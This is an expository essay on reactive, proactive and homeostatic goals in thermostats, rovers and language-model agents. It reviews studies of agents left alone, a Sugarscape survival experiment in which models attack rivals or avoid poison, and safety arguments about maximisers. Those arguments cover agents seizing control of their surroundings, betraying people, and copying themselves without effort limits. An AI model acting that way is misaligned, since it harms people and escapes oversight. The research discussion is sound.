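An agent can also suspend a maintenance goal, and then it stops monitoring. *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2014) discusses an airline that wants its aircraft to stay reliable. If an engine manufacturer commits to servicing the engines, the airline can suspend its own goal, and reactivate it if the manufacturer breaks the commitment. An airline that has suspended the goal may look as idle as one that is monitoring its engines, but only the monitoring airline will respond directly when an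 engine starts to fail.

### A rover that turns back too late

Suppose a rover is exploring the rim of a crater, 15 kilometres from its base. Its charge falls by 2 points per kilometre, and it has a reactive goal of keeping the charge above 20 points. When the charge reaches 20, the rover turns back. It can drive only another 10 kilometres, so it stops 5 kilometres short of the base.

A rover with a proactive goal would predict that the journey home will use 2 × 15 = 30 points of charge, and turn back when its charge falls to 30. It would arrive with no charge left, so a sensible designer would add a margin for soft sand or a wrong turn.

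Whether a rover counts as reactive depends on which condition we say it is maintaining. The rover that turns back at 20 is reacting if its goal is to stay above 20. If its goal is to avoid running out completely, it is acting in advance, though not early enough. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* that a designer who can't reliably predict battery use has to set a more conservative minimum, such as 20%, so that the agent can always get back to a charger. This minimum has to allow for the worst case, while an agent that can forecast its battery use can work out what it needs each time.

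### Experiments that compare the two kinds

Wu and colleagues measured the disadvantages of such caution. Their simulated rovers moved around a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with a charger in the centre, and had to visit up to 15 randomly chosen places. Each move used one of the battery's 40 units of charge. The reactive rovers could start to recharge only when the battery fell to 20 units, while the proactive ones compared their charge with the number of moves needed to return to the charger.

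Wu and colleagues tested proactive and reactive goals with the methods of Duff and colleagues and with a new scheduler, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing the next one. Every version visited all the places over 100 runs, so they compared the versions' battery use. With either approach, rovers with proactive goals used less battery than those with reactive goals. But the new scheduler with reactive goals also used less than the older approach with proactive goals, partly because it could combine moves that served several goals at once. How well a rover planned its trips could therefore matter more than whether its maintenance goal was proactive.

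No cell in this grid is more than about 20 moves from the centre, so a threshold of 20 was just high enough for the reactive rovers. The experiment shows that the rovers wasted energy by recharging too early, but it couldn't show what happens when a threshold is too low.

In *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans*, White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) tested what happens when failures do lasting damage. In their simulation, trucks delivered cargo while landslips blocked roads and rain made roads slippery and then flooded them. Other vehicles could help, such as bulldozers that cleared the roads. A failed action could damage a vehicle or destroy its cargo, which made later failures more likely.

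White and colleagues compared three groups of agents. The first used their system, CAMP-BDI, which checks each step of a plan before carrying it out. It estimates what the situation will be when the agent reaches that step and how likely the step is to succeed, and it changes the plan if the chance is too low. The second group made a new plan only after an action had failed, and the third could not recover from failures. Each group attempted 100 deliveries per run, with ten runs at each of four probabilities that a failure would cause damage.

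| | Probability of damage | CAMP-BDI | New plan after failure | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 20% | about 95% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| Deliveries completed | 80% | about 95% | 26.6% | 8.6% |
| Planner calls per completed delivery | 20% | 9.9 | 5.6 | not applicable |
| Planner calls per completed delivery | 80% | 11.0 | 19.9 | not applicable |

Success rates for single actions differed much less. At the 20% damage level, 99.8% of actions succeeded with CAMP-BDI and 89.6% with no recovery. But a delivery took about 15 actions, and if each has an 89.6% chance of success, all 15 succeed only about 19% of the time. The agents without recovery completed very close to that share of their deliveries.

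Preventing failures took more planning than recovering from them when damage was unlikely, and less when it was likely. The trials didn't include a setting where failures never did damage, and waiting for a failure would probably look better there. White and colleagues also expect that agents will always need some way to recover from failures, because some can't be foreseen, such as a road flooding while a truck is already on it.

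Once a road on its route has flooded, a CAMP-BDI truck predicts that its plan will fail there and takes another road before it reaches the water. It doesn't forecast the rain, so it acts after the disturbance but before the error, like the cow in cold air. The trucks that replanned only after failing were worse at completing their deliveries, but they had the same deliveries to make, and the trials give no reason to think that they were pursuing them any less.

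### Telling foresight from an early threshold

To find out which kind of regulation a system uses, an assessor should record when any warning appears, when the disturbance arrives, when the regulated variable starts to change, and when the system acts. If a furnace starts after the room has cooled, it is correcting an error. If it starts when the temperature drops outside but the room is still at 20 degrees, it is responding to the disturbance.

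If the furnace starts on a mild afternoon before a frost, it may be using a forecast or following a timer. The assessor can find out by sending it a false forecast of frost. A furnace on a timer will start at its usual hour regardless, while one that uses the forecast will heat the house in preparation for the frost. This matters for safety too, because a system that acts on forecasts may act before anybody expects it to.

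A fixed threshold can look like foresight if it is high enough. Suppose the designer of the crater rover raises the charge at which it turns back from 20 to 30. At 15 kilometres from the base, it now turns back at the same charge as a forecasting rover would. But the designer did the forecasting, by working out how far away the rover would be. To tell the two rovers apart, the assessor has to change the distance, and then the rate at which the rover uses its charge. The table gives the charge at which three rovers would turn back.

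| Distance from base | Charge used per kilometre | Fixed threshold of 30 | Rule of twice the distance | Forecast from current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 2 points | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 km | 2 points | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 km | 3 points | 30 | 30 | 45 |

In the second row, the rover with the fixed threshold turns back with 20 points more than it needs, which shows that it isn't forecasting. The rover that doubles the distance still appears to be forecasting. It takes its position into account, but its rule is set for a use of 2 points per kilometre. In the third row, a heavier load raises that use to 3 points, and both of these rovers stop 5 kilometres short of the base.

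Changing how much charge driving uses changes the effects of the rover's actions, so this is also a version of the causal test in *Discovering Agents*. The assessor should check why the third rover turned back at 45. If it did so on its first trip with the heavier load, it must have measured its battery use or had information about the load. If it did so only after running out of charge on an earlier trip, it learned the new rate of battery use from an error, even though it now acts before an error occurs.

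## Applying the tests to language models that wait for a prompt

An idle thermostat in a warm room still measures the temperature, and a rover checks its battery at every step. A chatbot does no such monitoring between messages. Its weights don't change, and it runs no computation for that conversation until the user writes again, so it doesn't detect whether the user has solved the problem another way in the meantime.

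An idle chatbot is therefore more like the airline that has suspended its maintenance goal than like the thermostat, which is still monitoring the temperature. The chatbot does have a policy, because its weights determine how probable each possible reply to a message is. But the policy covers requests to write a poem, to criticise one and to stop writing them, so it doesn't favour any of these outcomes until a message arrives.

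### What the disturbance is

A chatbot writes its reply one word fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A prompt starts this process, but after that the model works partly from its own output. It may write that a step was wrong and try another, but it receives no new information from outside before the reply ends. In this respect, a reply resembles the strike described in the 1943 paper, in which a snake aims at a frog but gets no further information from it once the strike begins.

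A user's message, such as "Shorten this letter to 200 words", both disturbs a chatbot and sets its target. With a thermostat, these are separate events, because a householder sets the target with the dial and cold air is the disturbance that starts the furnace. Since the message does both, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is pursuing a goal or only responding.

When a program calls the model repeatedly, the disturbance is separate from the instruction that sets the goal. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes agents that combine a language model with a memory and with tools such as search engines and databases. Suppose a user tells such an agent to fix some code until it passes its tests. The instruction stays in the text the model reads, and each test result arrives as new input. A failed test is then a disturbance, like cold air reaching a thermostat, and the instruction sets the goal,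 as the thermostat's dial does.

| System | What starts it | What sets its target | Can it detect a change that nobody reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | cold air | the dial | yes |
| Chatbot between messages | nothing | nothing yet | no |
| Chatbot writing a reply | the user's message | the same message | no |
| Agent in a loop | the latest tool result | the original instruction | yes, when it uses a tool |
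| Agent on a timer | the clock | a stored instruction | yes, each time it runs |

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) uses the thermostat to make a similar point. A sensor and a switch connect a thermostat to the world, while a language model alone has no such connection and usually needs a person to supply one. For an agent in a loop, the surrounding program supplies it.

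### Replacing the user with a timer

The lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) mention agentic systems "running 24/7". Such a system needs something other than a user to start it, most simply a clock. Suppose a program prompts a model every hour to check whether last night's backup worked and to run it again if it didn't. The model would compute the same probabilities if an employee typed the same text. Whether the system starts itself therefore depends only on whether its boundary includes the clock, as it did for the heater that comes on at six in the morning.

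The timer changes what the system can find out. A chatbot learns of a failed backup only if somebody mentions it, whereas an agent that runs every hour discovers it within the hour. This makes the agent better at keeping a condition true, but doesn't change its goal.

Whether the agent can change its own schedule matters more. If it can bring the next check forward after a failure, its output alters when and how its surroundings next act on it. This is the kind of control Barandiaran and colleagues meant when they required an agent to modulate its interactions. A fixed timer doesn't provide this control, even if the timer is inside the boundary.

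### What models write without a subject

Chatbots wait for instructions partly because of how developers train and package them. A *chat template* is a set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) found that models often responded to a vague opening such as "Let's think step by step" by asking what the user wanted if the opening was inside a template. Without the template, the models carried on writing.

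Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts without a template, 16,000 from each of 16 models. Each text began from one of 36 openings that suggested no subject, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. More than half the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of openly available models, was about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Llama models wrote most often about literature (9.1%). DeepSeek models wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

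These are strong habits, but writing about a subject habitually doesn't make it a goal. Kwon and Zou suspect the habits reflect the training data, and they found that the subjects a model wrote about most often were a poor guide to what it did well. To show that GPT-OSS was aiming at mathematics, somebody would have to steer the text to another subject and see whether it returned to mathematics.

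Some evidence suggests that language models stay on a topic once they have started on it. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) treated research papers as topics, and compared what models wrote when given information from one paper with what they wrote when given information from two. Longer or more ambiguous prompts did not make spontaneous changes of topic much more likely. This looks like persistence, but it may only mean that related text is the most probable continuation.

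Kwon and Zou's texts include a clearer case of persistence without a goal. Some settle into repeating a phrase, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. This happened in 10.3% of Qwen's outputs and 1.9% of DeepSeek's, and in more than 96% of all these cases the repetition continued until the text reached its maximum length.

### Agents that choose their own projects

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) put six models in a loop that restarted each one as soon as it finished a response. The agents could save notes and send messages to an operator, who generally wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: the agent set itself a project and carried it out, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or wrote philosophy about its own nature.

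| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 started from the behaviour of ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which some scent trails repel. It then worked out equations for the algorithm, wrote code to test it and found four bugs by reading the code, since it had no way to run it. No user had asked for any of this, and o3 worked on the project for most of the ten cycles. No agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

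The patterns may be less stable than three matching runs suggest. Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each fragment of text, and low values make repeated runs more alike. But Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced all three patterns, so low temperature can't fully explain the matching runs.

A bigger problem is that the agents had instructions. The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also called them agents "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, so an agent that picked a project was following instructions. The agents couldn't rest either, because the loop would start them again, much as the motor of Walter's tortoise runs at every level of light. The experiment is good evidence of which projects these models choose when told to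 choose, and it suggests that they can stay with a project that no user specified, but it isn't evidence that they would start one unprompted.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts this limit. It describes an agent that sets its own tasks, but holds that the implementation or the system prompt always constrains such an agent's goals, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". The agent could propose and solve tasks and reuse what it had stored in earlier runs, but its tasks were often repetitive and depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a task from cognitive science in which the learner picks what to work on. The models picked differently from people, so their choices don't simply copy people's.

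An agent's answers about what it is after may not be reliable. In a later experiment that Szeider describes, four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected each attempt for a new reason. They rated how unpleasant the task was from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose as the failures continued. Some of the agents also had a tool described as restoring their "equilibrium", but it only returned a reassuring message. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though the task was still impossible.

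### Treasure behind poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for a goal that could override an instruction. They put agents running on eight models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and the program removes any agent that runs out. The basic prompt sets no objective but states that the agents can die.

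In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami added the task of going north and collecting a treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or blocked by a poison zone. When it was blocked, the prompt warned that any agent stepping on the poison would "die soon".

| Models | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poisoned path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
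| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The headline fall from 100% to 33% therefore applies to three of the eight models, and three others didn't change. Every percentage is a multiple of a sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model and path, and 33% would mean two of the six.

It also isn't clear that the agents that stayed back were putting survival before the task. On the poisoned path, the three models that always complied got only 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that predicted this had no reason to cross even if it cared only about the treasure. A better test would use a poison that kills an agent only after it has collected the treasure, because then the two goals would lead to different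 actions.

In another experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in 16.7%. They think this suggests that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, since the agent behaved differently once survival was only a game. But it would be strange if one sentence could suppress such an instinct, and the sentence may have just made the text resemble a different kind of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the added sentence.

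The simulation also produced both types that Walter described. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were, like the fireside cat. GPT-4o agents in the same world kept exploring.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

Most users give a model a goal and want to know how hard it will pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities towards a given goal. A system may fail because it can't do something or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do, and scores such as MEG don't separate the two. Everitt and colleagues first test a model on the parts of a task, work out how well it could do on the whole, and then calculate

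`GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)`

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough to average 17. If its towers actually average 16, its score is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measurements allow.

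The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and a measuring tool with an error of about 10%. Models could measure a block any number of times. One task was to build the tallest tower. Another was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, first by only naming the arrangement and then by building it. While the models built, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. A last task combined measuring and building. Everitt and colleagues ran each of eight models 30 times on each task.

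Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they measured too little. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

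One extra task is a new form of the old disturbance test. Models were told to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and they could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. This suggests that the prompt supplies the target, but how hard a model works towards it depends largely on the model. The prompt also affects effort somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could do.

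A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because training may have given it different ones. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may train models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The scores also describe models available by early 2025. The method should work as well on models from late 2026, but those models may not have the same shortfalls.

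### Looking for the goal inside the model

A model might also fail because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move one square at a time through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt included the whole grid as text, with its walls and goal. The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

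The model sometimes went for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Where two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key on it 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, something learned in training was competing with the goal in the prompt, much as it did in the program that learned to "go right" and ran past its coin.

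They then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. A model that goes the wrong way because it has the goal's position wrong is still pursuing the goal, just as a thermostat with a candle beside its sensor is still regulating the temperature.

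This is suggestive, but across all moves the real grid predicted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstruction did (86.9% compared with 82.5%). The probes blur the positions of the model and the goal, which may explain the difference.

Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activity all at once. After the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before. For plans of five moves or more, it did better with the activity from before the reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, but guessing would do so in 0.1%. So the model seems to have a rough plan before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning makes the next move more definite.

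Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its activity with activity from a grid with the start or goal in a different place. This worked only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, and the experiments don't yet establish that the information about the goal causes the moves.

### Whether a prompt gives the model a goal

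The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that goals belong to systems with a feedback loop. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes some organisms as "feedback control systems that pursue goals". These organisms decide how best to pursue their goals and monitor how their actions turn out. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he recommends that AI researchers learn from how natural agents evolved. According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, an entry in the online reference work You On AI Field Guide, he argues that a thermostat has goal-directed agency and a language model doesn't, because the model only responds to stimuli. But according to another entry, *Michael Tomasello*, he compares language models to a thermostat and contrasts them with living agents. The entries contradict each other about the thermostat, though according to both he denies that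 language models have goal-directed agency.

This argument is fairly convincing when applied to a chatbot that writes one reply and stops, because the chatbot gets no feedback on whether its reply worked. It is much weaker when applied to an agent that runs a test, compares the result with its instruction and edits the program again, because the agent does get that feedback. According to the guide, Tomasello himself accepts that AI systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might have goal-directed agency.

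Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency are harder to meet. A looped agent might count as the active source of its interactions, particularly if it can change its own schedule. But engineers decide which programs belong to it, and it doesn't need to fix anyone's software to keep existing. On their account, neither it nor the thermostat is an agent, and adding a timer wouldn't change that. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Munoz-Gil (2024) instead require that an agent's history, its changing repertoire of actions and its surroundings always influence both what it does and what its goals are. They concluded that language models weren't agents yet, but that adding memory and tools might make them agents.

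*AI Wellbeing* (2025) holds that this has already happened. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. A program stores what each character observes, then has the model draw conclusions from these memories and write plans that guide what the character does next. The paper calls such systems "full-fledged planning agents". That seems a reasonable description of how they work, regardless of who chose their goals.

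Another possibility is that a prompt gives the system a temporary goal to pursue. Everitt and colleagues assume something like this when they treat the task as part of a model's input. This view fits their evidence rather well, since the models they tested worked towards the goal in the prompt and often tried again after a setback, some more than others. It also explains why an idle chatbot seems to have no particular goal. Its weights are like a thermostat with no temperature set, and the prompt supplies the setting for as long as it stays in the model's input.

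The word "reactive" can mislead here. *Defining AI Agents* describes a reactive architecture as one that applies fixed rules to its inputs without representing its surroundings internally. A chatbot is reactive in the sense that it waits for input, but GPT-OSS-20B appears to have a rough map of its grid, so it isn't reactive in the architectural sense. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we must look at both a system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent, and waiting for a prompt is little evidence of either.

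A goal that exists only as text is unusually easy to change. The user's instruction, search results and web pages all reach the model as text, so a sentence on a web page can act as a new instruction. In a thermostat, the air temperature it measures can't change its setting. Szeider warned his agents not to mistake a website's content for their prompt.

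## Judging whether a reactive or homeostatic design is safer

A thermostat turns the furnace off once the room reaches 20 degrees. Some AI safety researchers would like powerful AI systems to stop in the same way. They worry about *maximisers*, systems that always prefer more of some quantity. The standard example is the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that keeps making paperclips until it has used up the steel, electricity and land that people need for other things.

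A homeostatic system can take drastic steps to protect even a modest set-point, so having a level at which it stops doesn't by itself make it safer. How drastic those steps are depends largely on how far ahead the system plans, which the term "homeostatic" doesn't specify.

### The case for set-points

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should have goals more like those of animals. An animal needs both food and water, and too much food harms it just as too little does. Such an agent has to satisfy several needs, each with its own target. If one need is far from its target, the agent works on that one instead of pushing another further. Once all are close enough to their targets, it rests and doesn't look for more to improve.

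Pihlakas suggests a reward of this form:

`reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²`

The sum runs over the agent's needs, and each weight w shows how much that need matters. Because the formula squares the errors, missing one target by 10 loses the agent 100 points, while missing two targets by 5 each loses it 50. The agent therefore scores higher by keeping every need close to its target than by letting one go badly wrong.

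Suppose an agent has 150 metres of wire, and each paperclip uses one metre. Its operator wants 100 paperclips and 50 metres of wire left over, and both needs have a weight of 1. A maximiser with the same wire gets 2 points for every paperclip and 1 for every metre it leaves.

| Paperclips made | Wire left | Reward with set-points | Reward for the maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 m | −200 | 240 |
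| 100 | 50 m | 0 | 250 |
| 110 | 40 m | −200 | 260 |
| 150 | 0 m | −5,000 | 300 |

The agent with set-points stops at 100. The maximiser uses all the wire, even though it also gets points for saving wire, because a metre always earns more points as a paperclip than as saved wire. Pihlakas objects to adding up goals with fixed weights for this reason, and points out that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink.

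Set-points restrain an agent less if it also has a goal without a limit. If each paperclip also earned the first agent 20 points of profit, it would make 105 paperclips. If each one earned 400 points, it would use all the wire. Pihlakas accepts that some goals, such as making money, may have no natural upper limit, and recommends giving them diminishing returns so that they don't overwhelm the other goals.

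"Bounded" is also a slightly misleading word for these goals, because the reward can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit. If the penalty is the square of the distance from the target, a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing by 100 lowers the expected reward by 10, while missing by 3 for certain lowers it by 9. So the agent may put considerable effort into preventing an unlikely disaster. A designer could cap the penalty, but an agent that had already passed the cap would have no reason to keep things from getting worse.

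The formula's result also depends on how the designer counts. If a town is short of 100 meals, the penalty is 10,000 when the town is a single item in the sum, but only 100 when each of 100 residents is a separate item short of one meal. Pihlakas warns that dividing up a large discrepancy this way can make it nearly disappear.

Homeostatic machines do not always come to rest, either. If a heater set to 20 degrees shares a room with an air conditioner set to 18, both may run all day, each undoing the other's work, and use a great deal of electricity even though both set-points are modest. Pihlakas lists coordinating several agents as an open problem and thinks it will probably require some hierarchy of authority. Timing is another open problem. An agent that always attended to its largest error might spend most of its time travelling between food and water.

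### Predicting when the agent will turn against people

Defenders of homeostatic agents also argue that people could predict when one would cause trouble. A thirsty agent may push aside someone standing between it and the water, but it has no reason to do so after it has drunk. A paperclip maximiser might cooperate with people for decades and then betray them because it forecast that betrayal would produce slightly more paperclips. People would have to understand its whole plan to predict the betrayal.

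This is a good argument when people know what the agent needs. They may not know this about a trained system, such as the video-game program that learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Even if they know the need, they can't always predict how the agent will meet it. An agent that is low on charge may take electricity from the nearest source, which could be a hospital's generator.

Predictability also helps an attacker. Someone can keep a house cold by putting a candle beside the thermostat's sensor, and anyone who knows what an agent maintains and which signal it relies on can steer it in much the same way. This hardly matters for a tool that only its owner uses, but it matters much more for an AI that screens messages for fraud, because fraudsters are trying to get past it.

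Defenders of homeostatic designs point out that an attacker can also exploit a maximiser wherever its model of the world is wrong. But the argument for homeostatic agents was that their interests are unusually easy to work out, and an attacker can work them out too. Several independent sensors would help against someone who fools a thermostat with a candle, but not against someone who opens a window to make the furnace burn oil.

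### Does the agent also prevent future disturbances?

Critics of homeostatic designs argue that such an agent would be either a maximiser or not very powerful. If it responds to a disturbance by correcting the error and also trying to make future disturbances less likely, they say, it is a maximiser, because it seeks as much security as it can get. If it only corrects errors, it won't be very powerful, because a powerful agent has to be able to shape events that are far away or far in the future.

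A new example, with invented numbers, shows why the first half of the dilemma is serious. Suppose that each day brings a 1% chance of a disturbance so large that the agent can never correct it. By taking control of its surroundings, the agent could cut this to 0.01%. If the daily chance is d, the chance of staying in range for n days is

`P = (1 − d)ⁿ`

| Period the agent cares about | Chance of staying in range at 1% a day | Chance at 0.01% a day |
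|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 99.99% |
| 30 days | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 days | 0.004% | 90% |
| 100,000 days | practically 0 | 0.005% |

An agent that corrects only the present error gains nothing by taking control, while one that values the whole 1,000 days gains a great deal. If it values 100,000 days, even a daily risk of 0.01% is far too high, and it would have to cut that risk another hundredfold to get back to a 90% chance of avoiding failure for the whole period. More control is worth having as the period gets longer, even though the set-point is the same in every row.

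The dilemma leaves out agents between the two extremes, which look only a limited way ahead. Suppose an agent takes control only if this raises its chance of staying in range by at least 10 percentage points. It will take control if it cares about the next 11 days or the next 1,000, but not if it cares only about the next 10. An agent that looked a week ahead could stock up on oil before a frost but would have little reason to take over the oil company. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of an animal with needs, lowering the discount factor on later rewards similarly makes distant needs count for less.

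A second answer is to give the agent a set-point for risk, such as keeping its chance of leaving the range in the next 30 days below 5%. In the example, the agent would cut the daily risk from 1% to about 0.17% and then stop, whereas a maximiser of security would keep reducing it. This answer seems better to me than denying that the agent plans ahead, but a designer who wants the agent to stop has to accept that it will probably leave the range eventually. At a daily risk of 0.17%, it has only about an 18% chance of staying in range for 1,000 days.

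However, an agent can't be certain of its own risk estimates and might devote a lot of resources to checking them, so the checking needs a limit too. Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety rules, since an AI could use enormous resources to verify that it was perfectly safe.

The other half of the dilemma, that an agent without long-term aims can't be powerful, is less convincing. A Go program can search many moves ahead without aiming at anything beyond the current game, so an agent can be highly skilled with a short horizon. Defenders also point out that people plan well although most of their needs come and go. Critics answer that the people who accomplish the most often pursue money or power far beyond what they need. Both observations seem true, but neither shows what training would produce in an AI.

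### Building a helper that doesn't stop

An agent could also stay within its own limits but build another agent that lacks them. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and it loses a little reward for every effort it makes. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because the extra security isn't worth the lost reward. But it might copy its own program, delete the effort penalty, and run the copy. The copy would then work without rest to raise the chance that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Having several needs doesn't obviously prevent this, because the original can attend to its other needs while the copy builds the fortress.

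One reply is to penalize the original agent for the side effects of whatever its helper does. If the fortress uses steel that the agent is supposed to conserve, the agent receives a penalty. This works only for side effects that the designer thought to include.

Another reply is that somebody who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, not have an AI guard them forever. This is sensible, but it favours a task that ends over a set-point that the agent must hold indefinitely. The task is safer for this particular risk because an agent that only has to deliver 100 paperclips has nothing to protect after the delivery, whereas something could always go wrong later for an agent with a maintenance goal.

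### Whether competition would favour maximisers

Even if homeostatic agents are safer, they might lose out to agents that seek more control. If the example with the daily risks started with 1,000 agents of each kind, about 905 of those that took control would still be in range after 1,000 days, and probably none of the others would be.

Defenders reply that an agent can survive without an endless project such as making paperclips, which only uses up resources. They also expect other agents to prefer trading partners whose betrayals they can foresee. Critics answer that a maximiser could behave like a homeostatic agent nearly all the time and break its agreements only when a rare opportunity was large enough. Training might not make it good at this, since it would get little practice.

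All of this is close to guesswork, and the outcome probably depends on how agents are selected. Developers who choose which agents to run can favour those that stop. If agents copy themselves and compete for computers and money, those that secure their surroundings have the advantage described in the example. They don't need to maximise anything except their own security to have this advantage, but even that may be dangerous.

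### Whether language models keep to a set-point

The arguments so far concern agents that have a set-point. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether language models behave as if they had one when a task calls for it. Its four experiments use themes from biology and economics. For example, a model may have to keep a quantity near a target or balance several objectives over many steps.

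The models often began well, and in some trials they succeeded to the end. In others, after a period of success, they kept increasing the quantity regardless of the target, or they pursued one objective and neglected the rest. They usually didn't recover. The failures began at different times, but the actions that followed tended to be similar. In one task, an explicit hint to balance the objectives helped considerably, though some runs still failed after a good start.

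Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, conclude that language models look bounded but have an underlying bias towards maximising a single objective. They stress that the models' failures consistently resembled those of a runaway maximiser, so the models hadn't simply become incoherent.

The researchers also consider a simpler possible cause of the resemblance, which is that the model is repeating its earlier actions. After many steps, most of a language model's input is a record of what it has done. Suppose a model should keep its food at 10 units, and it loses 1 unit per step. It eats 2 units per step until it reaches 10, and should then eat 1. If it keeps eating 2 because the record is full of steps in which it ate 2, its food will reach 60 after another 50 steps, which looks like maximising. An experimenter could tell the two apart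 by offering portions of 5. A maximiser would take them, while a model that was repeating itself would keep eating 2.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that the record matters. In a stock-trading simulation, recent models had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. They mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they received a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. So an agent that resists direct pressure can still inherit an error from its predecessor's notes, which is a problem for any system that hands long tasks from one model to another.

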